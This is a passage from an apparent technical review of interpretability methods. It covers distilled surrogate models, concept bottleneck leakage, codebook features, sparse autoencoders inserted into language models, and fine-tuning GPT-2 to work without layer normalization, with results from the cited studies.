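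DistilGPT-2 may have preserved these roles mainly because it started as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2, rather than because it was trained to imitate GPT-2. All three matched heads have the same number within their layer in both models (head 1 of layer 9 matches head 1 of layer 4, for example), as we would expect if the roles came with the copied weights. A tree, or a network trained from random weights, starts with nothing copied from the original, so its internal resemblance to the original could well be weaker.

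Haskins and Adams also propose a single alignment score. They pair each component of the original with the most similar one in the surrogate, multiply the similarity by how closely the two components' importance agrees, and average over the pairs. GPT-2 and its surrogate, DistilGPT-2, score 0.95 on number sequences. BERT and DistilBERT score only 0.89 even though they are closer in performance, so performance gaps are a poor guide to internal differences. The score should be treated with caution, however, because GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 still get 0.92 on a task that only GPT-2 can do.

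That task is to complete sentences like "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to", where the answer is Ann. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports that GPT-2 favours the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. No head in DistilGPT-2 took over from the late GPT-2 heads that copy the correct name. On a second task, naming a year later than a given one, accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 87.3%, and a head in layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as GPT-2's layer-9 comparison head (correlation 0.945). The paper calls this remapping, but these are the same two heads as in the number task, so inheritance is again the simpler explanation. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also did not verify the rest of that circuit. The collapse on names would show up in any output test on such sentences, but it is easy to miss in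 an average over general text, where DistilGPT-2 still writes fluently.

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) gives stronger evidence that training one model to match another's outputs does little to make their internals match. The researchers paired attention heads in two Llama models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, by how much ablating each head hurt performance. They then trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one on questions about which object is in which box. Training on the larger model's answers improved accuracy, but the similarity of the paired heads' activations rose only from 0.37 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation between the heads' causal effects rose from 0.18 to 0.27. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded similar activations in the paired heads, the two figures reached 0.71 and 0.55.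 Imitating a network layer by layer is based on the same idea of training directly for internal resemblance.

Distillation can also make a surrogate simpler than the model it imitates. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) measured interactions, the joint effects of groups of input words on the output, in three families of models. Far more interactions were close to zero after distillation, and ordinary fine-tuning did not have a similar effect. A tidy pattern in a surrogate may therefore come from the distillation.

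The evidence is mixed. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that image models can pick up more than answers from the original, including where it looks for an object, which doctored images fool it and which changes to an image it ignores. These are still facts about how outputs respond to inputs, but they go well beyond agreement on a test set. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024) counts a surrogate as a good stand-in only if its outputs stay the same under the same changes to the data as the original's. In an earlier version, *What Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, matching the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input, was one of the methods that improved the transfer of mechanisms, though the transfer was still imperfect. In the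 example with A and B, comparing Jacobians would expose the surrogate, provided the features could vary smoothly, because only the surrogate's output responds to B.

Tree-building methods can also use the original network's internals. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that efficiently extracts a tree if the network's activations linearly encode whether an input satisfies each partial path of tests through the tree. There would be some reason to think such a tree describes what the network represents, but only where that assumption holds.

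### The surrogate as a summary

The best defence of surrogates is that many users don't want to know the network's mechanism. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* says that a surrogate lets people reason with a small model directly instead of querying a large one. A hospital that wants to know roughly which patients a network flags can learn a lot from a tree with 15 tests and 94% fidelity, even if the network works in some other way.

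A summary of a model needs a stated scope. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, defines fidelity relative to a particular set of inputs and recommends flagging regions where a surrogate of the whole model is unreliable. The original model's advantage over simpler ones may lie in those regions. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that surrogates could closely fit a network's predictions and still miss its gains in accuracy over simpler models. Several surrogates predicted less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

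Even a summary that matches a model's outputs perfectly doesn't establish how the model computes them. For example, some algorithms convert a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, into a single tree that gives the same output on every possible input but involves no voting.

A high-fidelity surrogate can predict the original's answers on inputs like those tested, and it can suggest which features to investigate. It doesn't show that the original uses those features, or that it ignores the ones the surrogate leaves out. In the bail study, the surrogate without race predicted 98.2% of the original's decisions, even though the original did use race. A better check is to change only a defendant's recorded race and run the original again.

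## Concept layers, codebooks and sparse autoencoders inserted into a model

Researchers can keep most of the original network and insert a bottleneck instead of training a surrogate. If everything that affects the output has to pass through a readable code, reading that code should show what the output depends on. But the code may carry information that its labels don't describe, and the rest of the network may process the code differently from the activations it replaced.

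### Named concepts as a bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split an image classifier into two functions, so that its prediction is f(g(x)). The function g turns an image x into scores for a list of named concepts, such as "bone spurs", and f predicts the answer from those scores alone. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, then train each neuron to match its concept. This requires training images on which people have labelled the concepts. They compared three ways of training:

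- *Independent.* g learns to predict the concepts from the images, while f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- *Sequential.* g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- *Joint.* Both learn at once, and the loss is the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts.

The two tasks were grading arthritis in knee x-rays via 10 concepts and identifying 200 bird species via 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

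| Model | X-ray grade, root mean square error | Bird species, error rate | Bird attributes, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck didn't worsen predictions on the x-rays, but it raised the error rate on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. The last column is more relevant to whether the explanation also applies to the standard network. That network has no concept neurons, so Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to its activations. The probes made about three times as many errors in predicting the attributes as the bottleneck models did. The standard network therefore doesn't hold the attributes in the same accessible form, and an explanation in terms of wing colour could be true of the bottleneck model but false of the standard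 network.

### Leakage

In most of these models, f receives a probability for each concept rather than a yes or no, and small differences in that probability can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose a model scores "has a yellow belly" at 0.51 for every warbler and 0.59 for every finch, and all of these birds have yellow bellies. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept predictions are 100% accurate. But f can separate the two groups perfectly with a threshold of 0.55. Someone reading the concept layer would think that belly colour determined the classification, although it is the same in both groups.

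*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer y that the soft scores ĉ add to the hard yes-or-no concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. If warblers and finches are equally common, knowing that the belly is yellow leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species, and knowing the exact score leaves none. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, the most possible in this example.

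Leakage also occurs in trained models. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a test with handwritten digits in which the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contained no 4s or 5s. The correct concept labels were therefore always "no" and could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet the soft scores predicted whether a digit was odd or even better than the hard ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that this happens because computing a concept score projects the image onto a few directions, and the projection preserves some of the image's structure. For example, a 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, and f can learn to use that difference.

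Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the loss. Training rewards each unit for containing its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else, so in the extreme case a single unit could encode the whole image. This also undermines interventions. To switch a concept on, researchers usually set its unit to the 95th percentile of the values it takes. In the bird example, this would push the score well above 0.55, and the model would classify every warbler as a finch, even though the intervention is only meant to indicate a yellow belly. Almudévar and colleagues add a loss term that pulls each unit towards a value that depends only on its concept, which would bring the scores of 0.51 and 0.59 closer together.

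High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, so researchers need a separate check. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, then trains a classifier on only the least relevant ones. If the learned scores for these concepts predict the answer better than the true labels do, the scores contain extra information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) examined what in the image affects the scores and reported that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

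### Hard concepts and side channels

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.51 and 0.59, along with any information the model was encoding in that difference. If two species share every attribute on the list, f can no longer distinguish them, and accuracy falls. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* also warns that leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take, so rounding may not remove all of it. For instance, a jointly trained model could mark a species by consistently getting one of its attributes wrong.

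Another option is to add a side channel, an unlabelled path for information the listed concepts miss. Accuracy recovers, but the model no longer has a true bottleneck. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can then intervene on one concept in isolation, because the image still affects the answer through the side channel. The model may also rely heavily on that channel. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), restricting such models to their concepts alone can make them substantially worse at the task. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes designs that use adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel. This keeps the two paths from duplicating each other, but it doesn't make the side channel interpretable.

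### Concept layers on a frozen network

Retraining a network around concepts takes a lot of compute, and few datasets have concept labels. A post-hoc concept bottleneck needs less compute. It freezes the trained network, fits a map from its activations to concept scores, and trains a new final classifier on those scores. Everything before the map is unchanged, so the method seems well suited to explaining the original network.

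Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that accuracy is a very poor indicator of whether concept scores match their labels. When they replaced the concepts with meaningless random mixtures of the activations, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was close to that achieved with the same number of real concepts.

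The altered model could follow the original's computation almost exactly even if every label in its concept layer were wrong, because the new classifier can reconstruct the original activations from the scores. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. One score, labelled "striped", is actually a₁ + a₂ = 4, and another, labelled "red", is actually a₁ − a₂ = 2. Half the sum of the scores is 3 and half their difference is 1, so the new classifier can recover both activations and then do whatever the original network did with them. Real layers have far more activations, but if these lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random scores are generally enough to reconstruct them.

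Schmalwasser and colleagues tested for this using synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew every true concept. They compared the usual trained classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. With 36 classes, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| How the concept layer learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained classifier | Accuracy with fixed rule |
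|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images from the task, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| A visually different set of images, correct labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Images from the task, labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out, but the detector's errors were systematic, and the concept layer learned them. The detector had trained on natural photographs and had trouble with geometric shapes on a white background, so 4% is probably worse than the result would be on ordinary images. The trained classifier still scored 100% in every row, so final accuracy alone would not have shown any difference between the four concept layers.

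### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, let the network learn its own code, so that nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. They give a layer a codebook, a list of vectors that they call codes, and process each activation vector as follows:

1. They compare the vector with every code by cosine similarity, which depends on direction and not on length.
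2. They keep the k most similar codes.
3. They replace the activation vector with the sum of those codes.

A code is either on or off, so it can't represent the difference between 0.51 and 0.59. With k = 1 and 10,000 codes, a codebook passes on at most log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, for each token. Few networks would work well under this limit without further training, so Tamkin and colleagues fine-tune the whole model on the usual next-token loss, plus a term that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Performance was significantly worse when they trained only the codebooks and kept the rest of the model fixed, so the finished model's performance depends partly on changes to its other weights.

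Tamkin and colleagues' clearest results come from a small transformer trained to imitate a machine with 100 states, each of which can lead to 10 others. The transformer receives the states as two-digit numbers. Individual codes came to represent individual states, and detected them with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best single neurons. Interventions on the codes also gave good causal evidence about the codebook model. When the active codes in the MLP layers were replaced with the codes for another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to what should follow that other state. Replacing the codes in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect.

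That model made valid moves only 63.7% of the time, though, compared with 96.8% for the original transformer without codebooks. A version with k = 128 reached 95.8%, but it represents each 128-dimensional vector as a sum of 128 codes, which is hardly simpler. On roughly a third of moves, the original must do something that the more readable 63.7% model does not, and the code-swapping experiment can't show what it is.

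The measured effect of codebooks on a language model's loss depends on the baseline. A one-layer model of children's stories had a loss of 1.66 with codebooks on its attention heads and 1.57 when fine-tuned on the same data without them, so the codebooks raised the loss by 0.09. Comparing with the model before any fine-tuning, which had a loss of 1.82, would hide this increase. The increase was larger for a 410-million-parameter model of Wikipedia text, which had a loss of 2.74 with codebooks and 2.41 without. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters did slightly better than the codebook model, with a loss of 2.72.

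Activating the codes for a topic made these models write about it. The share of the Wikipedia model's samples that mentioned video games rose from 2.5% to 55% when one of the eight codes in each relevant codebook was the topic code, and to 75% when all eight were. However, both language models had codebooks only on their attention heads, so their MLPs could write anything to the residual stream without passing it through a codebook. The active codes are therefore at best a partial account of what either model computes.

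### Splicing a sparse autoencoder into a frozen model

A sparse autoencoder can also serve as a bottleneck. Researchers usually train one without changing the model. If they then replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the remaining layers, only the information encoded in the autoencoder's few active features passes through that point.

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations imperfectly, and the later layers have to work from that reconstruction. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites an earlier finding that inserting one autoencoder into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Errors also accumulate when several layers have autoencoders. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 3.55 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with three autoencoders and 7.83 with seven,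 at which point the model can barely predict text. Circuit studies therefore often add the missing part back as an error term, which restores the original activations but leaves part of the explanation unreadable.

Freezing the model helps because every weight outside the autoencoder stays the same, so any discrepancy from the original model starts at a known place. But an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations may use features to represent parts of them that the model hardly uses, and lose small parts that matter.

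Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, addressed this by changing what the autoencoder learns from. They compared three losses, again with the language model frozen:

L_local = ‖a − â‖² + φ‖z‖₁

L_e2e = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

L_e2e+ds = L_e2e + weighted average over later layers k of ‖a_k − â_k‖²

Here a is the layer's activation vector, â is the autoencoder's version of it, and z lists the strengths of the features. The φ term penalizes their total strength, which keeps most features off. y and ŷ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the autoencoder. The local loss trains the autoencoder to reproduce the activations at one layer, the end-to-end loss trains it to preserve only the model's outputs, and the last version trains it to preserve both the outputs and the activations at every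 later layer.

Braun and colleagues inserted each kind of autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which has a loss of 3.139 on their data without an autoencoder. They picked three autoencoders that raised the loss by similar amounts.

| Training target | Active features per token | Increase in loss | Error at later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| This layer's activations | 69.4 | 0.145 | low |
| Outputs only | 27.5 | 0.144 | much higher |
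| Outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | low |

End-to-end training is a clear success on outputs and sparsity, since it needs well under half as many features for the same loss. The last column shows the tradeoff.

### The same output by another route

Inserting an autoencoder can change how a model computes its answer even when the model's weights are frozen. A network has many routes from a given layer to the output, and the autoencoder controls which of them receive a signal.

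Suppose the next layer has two neurons. One reads the activation along direction u, and the other reads it along direction v. The logit for some word is the first neuron's output plus twice the second's. On one input, the original activation is 2 along u and 0 along v.

| | Along u | Along v | Outputs of the two neurons | Logit | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 | none |
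| Faithful autoencoder | 2 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2φ |
| Unfaithful autoencoder | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 2 | φ |

Both autoencoders reproduce the output exactly, so the KL divergence is zero for each. The unfaithful one uses a neuron that is inactive in the original model on this input. Its total loss is lower because a weaker feature can produce the same output through v, so end-to-end training would favor it. Anyone who read its features would conclude that v produces the word.

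Comparing the next layer's activations reveals the substitution. The neurons output 0 and 1 where they should output 2 and 0, a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5, and the added term in L_e2e+ds penalizes this error unless its weight is very small. In GPT-2, this term reduced the later-layer errors to about the level of the locally trained autoencoder. It also made the features more reproducible. Runs that used it found similar features from different random starting points. Two runs trained only to match outputs found quite different features, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same outputs by different paths.

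Matching later activations is a much stronger requirement than matching outputs, but squared error gives the most weight to the largest directions, and the bracket-matching studies showed that a direction's size can be a very poor guide to its importance. The autoencoder was also trained to minimize this error, so a low value is weaker evidence than success on a test it was not trained for, such as predicting the effect of an intervention.

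### Fine-tuning a model around its autoencoder

Chen and colleagues reversed the procedure. They froze a finished autoencoder and adjusted the language model to work with it, using low-rank adaptation, which adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix:

W₀x becomes W₀x + ABx

W₀ holds the original weights and stays fixed. A and B are thin matrices with few entries, so the correction AB can change the layer only in a limited number of directions. Training adjusts the corrections to minimize the KL divergence between the model's outputs with the autoencoder inserted and the original model's outputs.

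On Google's Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of this training removed 30% to 55% of the loss that the autoencoder had added. With seven autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78. However, the loss got worse on 37% of individual tokens. The average can therefore improve while the altered model becomes a poorer guide to many individual predictions, perhaps including the one a researcher wants to explain.

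Because the corrections are trained only on outputs, they could in principle change how the model computes those outputs, and here the later weights can change too. Chen and colleagues checked for this by comparing activations after the autoencoder with the original model's on 500,000 tokens. Fine-tuning slightly reduced the average distance and slightly raised the average cosine similarity, so the adapted model was marginally closer to the original than the unadapted model with the autoencoder was. This suggests that the computation did not change greatly overall, but a small average change could still conceal a different mechanism for a particular behaviour. Chen and colleagues also do not establish whether the method helps researchers find more faithful circuits.

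They also ran the fine-tuned models with the autoencoder removed, which shows how far the model itself has moved. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the results were:

| Model | Original | Original with autoencoder | Fine-tuned with autoencoder | Fine-tuned, autoencoder removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 68.8% |

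The fine-tuned models remain about as capable as the originals, but still lose around four points when the autoencoder is inserted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes. They reply that anyone who inserts an autoencoder is already studying an altered model, and that their model's outputs are closer to the original's. This is a fair point when the alternative is an unadapted autoencoder with no error term. It is less persuasive for studying how the original's later layers use a feature, because fine-tuning has changed those layers.

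### Language models with a built-in concept layer

Several recent projects put concept layers into language models. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) reviews this work and notes that many methods depend on a fixed list of concepts, concepts proposed by another language model, or a single concept stage near the output. Its own design learns unnamed concept dimensions and exposes them at selected layers.

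The largest-scale evidence on cost comes from Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a layer between the transformer and its output step that splits the final vector h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

The vector k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, û is a weighted sum of directions for about three times as many unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. Because the output step is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

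Substituting the definition of ε gives h̄ = h, so while the remainder is present, the layer passes on the same vector it received and the sum is exact however poor the concepts are. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on how much the model relies on the concepts rather than on ε. Madsen and colleagues encourage this reliance by randomly dropping ε during training and by sometimes substituting the true concept labels, which also discourages leakage. By the end of pretraining, about 85% of the total size of the contributions came from concepts, but that figure includes the unnamed ones. The researchers also tried removing ε altogether, which would make the layer a true bottleneck, but kept it because the model lost too much capability.

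The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. On average the model scores within roughly 10% of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, but those models also differ from it in data and design. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models in pairs, with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of compute, which gives a cleaner comparison. The increase in loss from adding the layer did not grow with scale. Loss fell faster with compute in the models that had the layer, though Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the very smallest ones, where the layer was bigger than the rest of the network and held performance back. These pairs measure the layer's effect on loss, but not whether a model with the layer reaches its predictions in the same way as its counterpart without it. Each model was trained from scratch,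 so neither model in a pair is an altered version of the other. An explanation of Steerling-8B describes that model rather than a counterpart without the layer, which is enough for someone who intends to use it.

Even there, the labels need testing. Late in pretraining, the named and unnamed concepts began to carry overlapping information, a form of leakage that had not appeared in the smaller trial runs. Madsen and colleagues also tried to steer a late checkpoint by adding a concept's direction to its activations. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept's presence in the text averaged 1.07 with steering and 0.91 when they asked for it in the prompt, but writing quality was 0.97 with steering and 1.59 with prompting. Some rarer concepts did not activate at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attributed both problems to the absence of such interventions in training, and added a steering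 phase to the next stage.

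## Removing layer normalization from GPT-2 by fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model around a layer they had added. Researchers have also removed layer normalization from a model, then fine-tuned the model until it worked without it. Layer normalization is a rescaling step that complicates almost any exact analysis.

### What layer normalization does

Every attention and MLP part in GPT-2 reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and the model rescales the stream once more before computing its logits. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so it has 25 of these steps. For a stream vector x, each one computes

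LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the entries of x, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Researchers can merge every step into the neighbouring weights except the division by σ, because σ depends on every entry of x.

Suppose earlier parts of the model write (7, −7, 7, −7) to a stream with four entries. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 7, so after layer normalization the next part reads (1, −1, 1, −1). If an attention head then adds (10, −10, 0, 0), the standard deviation rises to 13 and the next part reads about (1.31, −1.31, 0.54, −0.54). The last two entries shrink by almost half, although the head wrote nothing to them. In a real model, every component changes how strongly later parts read the output of every other component.

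*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) lists three consequences of layer normalization. A direction in the residual stream has no fixed effect on the logits, researchers cannot split the model exactly into separate paths, and it is unclear whether the model uses the division by the standard deviation, σ, as part of its computation. Researchers often treat σ as a constant when they trace a circuit, but the model still divides by its actual value, which varies with the input.

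### Removing one step at a time

Heimersheim made the constant permanent. The standard deviation varies little between ordinary tokens, so this looks like a mild change, but making it everywhere at once damaged GPT-2 Small beyond repair. Changing one step at a time, with fine-tuning in between, worked. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters. For GPT-2 Small the procedure runs as follows:

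1. They fine-tune the model normally for 20 steps of about half a million tokens each. The text comes from OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data.
2. They replace σ in front of the first MLP with its current average over all tokens, and keep that number fixed from then on.
3. They fine-tune for two steps, do the same to the next MLP, and continue through all 12 layers.
4. They repeat this for the inputs to the attention queries and keys, and then for the inputs to the values, which are more sensitive and get three steps each.
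5. They remove the final normalization at step 104 and fine-tune until step 300.

The first token of a sequence needs special care because its standard deviation is far above average. Baroni and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary loss:

L_aux = λ · average over tokens t of (σ_t − σ̂)²

σ_t is the standard deviation at token t just before the final normalization, σ̂ is the average for ordinary tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term pushes all tokens towards a similar scale, so that one constant suits them all. It also means that the procedure deliberately reshapes the model's activations as well as removing a step.

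### A control for the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning alone changes a model, so Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of each model for the same number of steps and with the same learning rates, but kept normalization and left out the auxiliary loss. They measured loss on OpenWebText and on the Pile, a more varied collection that includes computer code and legal documents. They also measured it on a version of the Pile that excluded every sequence containing a token absent from their sample of OpenWebText.

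| Model | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile | Full Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, original | 3.101 | 2.790 | 2.845 |
| GPT-2 Small, control | 3.013 | 2.811 | 2.851 |
| GPT-2 Small, no normalization | 3.080 | 2.876 | 2.885 |
| GPT-2 XL, original | 2.557 | 2.374 | 2.444 |
| GPT-2 XL, control | 2.480 | 2.382 | 2.467 |
| GPT-2 XL, no normalization | 2.505 | 2.399 | 130.220 |

Removing normalization from GPT-2 Small raises its loss on OpenWebText by 0.067, from 3.013 in the control to 3.080. The original model's loss is 3.101, so without the control the removal would seem to be an improvement, because the extra training on OpenWebText lowers the loss by more than the removal raises it. For GPT-2 XL on the filtered Pile, comparing with the original model instead overstates the increase. The loss without normalization is 0.025 above the original, but the control is also 0.008 above it, which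 leaves about 0.017 for the removal and the auxiliary loss together.

These drops in performance are small, but longer fine-tuning did not reduce them. For comparison, Heimersheim estimated that shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 million parameters to 93 million would increase the loss by roughly 0.05.

### Two interpretability methods on the new models

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component contributes to each logit directly, leaving out its effects through later layers. It takes the component's output c, divides it by the σ from the full run, and multiplies the result by W_U, the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. To get the exact direct effect, one has to remove c from the final stream r and normalize again:

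direct effect = LN(r)W_U − LN(r − c)W_U

In the four-entry example, suppose a logit equals the first entry of the normalized vector. Direct logit attribution gives the attention head a contribution of 10/13, or 0.77. But removing the head lowers the logit from 1.31 to 1, a direct effect of 0.31, because the divisor also shrinks and the other components contribute more. With a fixed divisor, the two calculations always agree.

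Across the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error of direct logit attribution was 49% of the average direct effect. It was 58% in the control and 0% in the model without normalization. The 0% follows from the algebra and does not correct any attribution in the original model. Researchers can already compute a head's exact direct effect in the original with the formula above, as Baroni and colleagues did to measure the error. In the altered model, unlike in the original, the direct effects of all components sum to the logits, apart from a constant.

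Attribution patching did not improve. It is a shortcut for activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one prompt, copy in an activation from another, and record how the output changes. Because this takes a separate run for each activation, attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from the gradient, as if the output responded in a straight line:

change in output ≈ gradient · (copied activation − current activation)

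Many researchers blamed normalization for the errors in this estimate. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts like the earlier one about Ann and Tom. Removing normalization did not reduce the error relative to the control (the average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082). The softmax in attention and the nonlinear function in the MLPs remain, and they are probably the main source of error.

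### Confidence neurons that no longer do anything

Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP have large output weights but hardly change the ranking of the possible next tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained that these neurons write along directions that W_U maps almost to zero, so they barely affect the logits directly. But they lengthen the stream vector, which raises σ, and the final normalization then shrinks all the logits together. This flattens the probabilities without changing their order, as a higher temperature does in distillation. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once with σ held at its earlier value. Holding σ fixed made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, but for these neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

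Baroni and colleagues used weights to search for these neurons in GPT-2 Medium, and the same three ranked highest in the original, the control and the model without normalization. When they fixed all three at their average activations, the entropy of the original model's predictions fell by over 3%, meaning that it became more confident, while its loss changed by only 0.1%. Neither figure changed in the model without normalization. A comparison of weights would therefore match these neurons across the two models and miss that they no longer regulate confidence once normalization is removed.

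The neurons' effect was also weaker in the control, so fine-tuning alone had disabled part of the mechanism, for reasons that Baroni and colleagues could not explain. A summary post by the same team, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports that the neurons' effect in the original GPT-2 XL was about a tenth as strong as in GPT-2 Small and went in the opposite direction.

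GPT-2 Medium became overconfident without normalization. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.019 to 0.034. The dead neurons are only part of the reason. Ablating the same kind of neurons in the GPT-2 Small control lowered its entropy to that of the altered model, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

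Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, point to another cause. With a final normalization, doubling the stream vector h changes nothing, so training cannot lower the loss just by making h longer. Without one, the logits grow with h. If the correct token has probability p and its logit leads the next highest by m > 0, they prove that

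∇ℓ · h ≤ −(1 − p)m

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The right-hand side is negative, so whenever the model is already right, training can reduce the loss further by lengthening h and raising the model's confidence. Their experiments with small models showed this growth in the logits when nothing held the scale in place.

Removing normalization also changed the first token's vector, which grows to a length of about 3,600 in the original GPT-2 Medium and in the control but stays between 300 and 500 in the altered model. Such huge vectors are known to be connected with attention sinks, in which many heads attend mostly to the first token. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalization makes the sinks possible by turning these vectors into nearly constant ones. Yet the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell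 only from 55.3% to 45.3%. The altered model must produce most of its sinks without the huge vectors, so a researcher who studied it to explain sinks might well describe a mechanism that the original does not use.

### Three sequences with enormous losses

On the full Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization has a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians are close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the difference to three of the 10,000 test sequences. Each sequence has about 1,000 tokens, so these three make up 0.03% of the text. To raise the overall mean by 128, their tokens must have an average loss of more than 400,000.

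When a model is confidently wrong, its loss is roughly the gap between its highest logit and the logit of the correct token, so these logits must differ by hundreds of thousands. This can't happen in the original model, because dividing by the actual σ always produces a vector of moderate length. Dividing by a constant leaves an oversized vector oversized, and later layers can enlarge it further. In one of the three sequences, a file of program code, the loss first passed 50 at a tab near the beginning and soon fell back. It later jumped to about 600,000 at the start of a function and stayed in the thousands or higher over the following lines.

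Baroni and colleagues link the failures to tokens and combinations of tokens that were missing from the fine-tuning text, such as a tab right after a line break. But an unfamiliar token is not enough by itself to cause a failure, since by their count the Pile has about four tabs per sequence, and nearly all of those sequences caused no failure.

Whether the alteration looks harmless therefore depends on the statistic and the test set. Three sequences are too few to move the median, and the filter removes the kind of text that triggers the failure. The mean over the unfiltered test set reveals the problem, but wrongly suggests that the model is useless everywhere. The filter is reasonable for comparing ordinary performance, but less suitable for deciding whether one model can substitute for another, because it discards the inputs on which they differ most.

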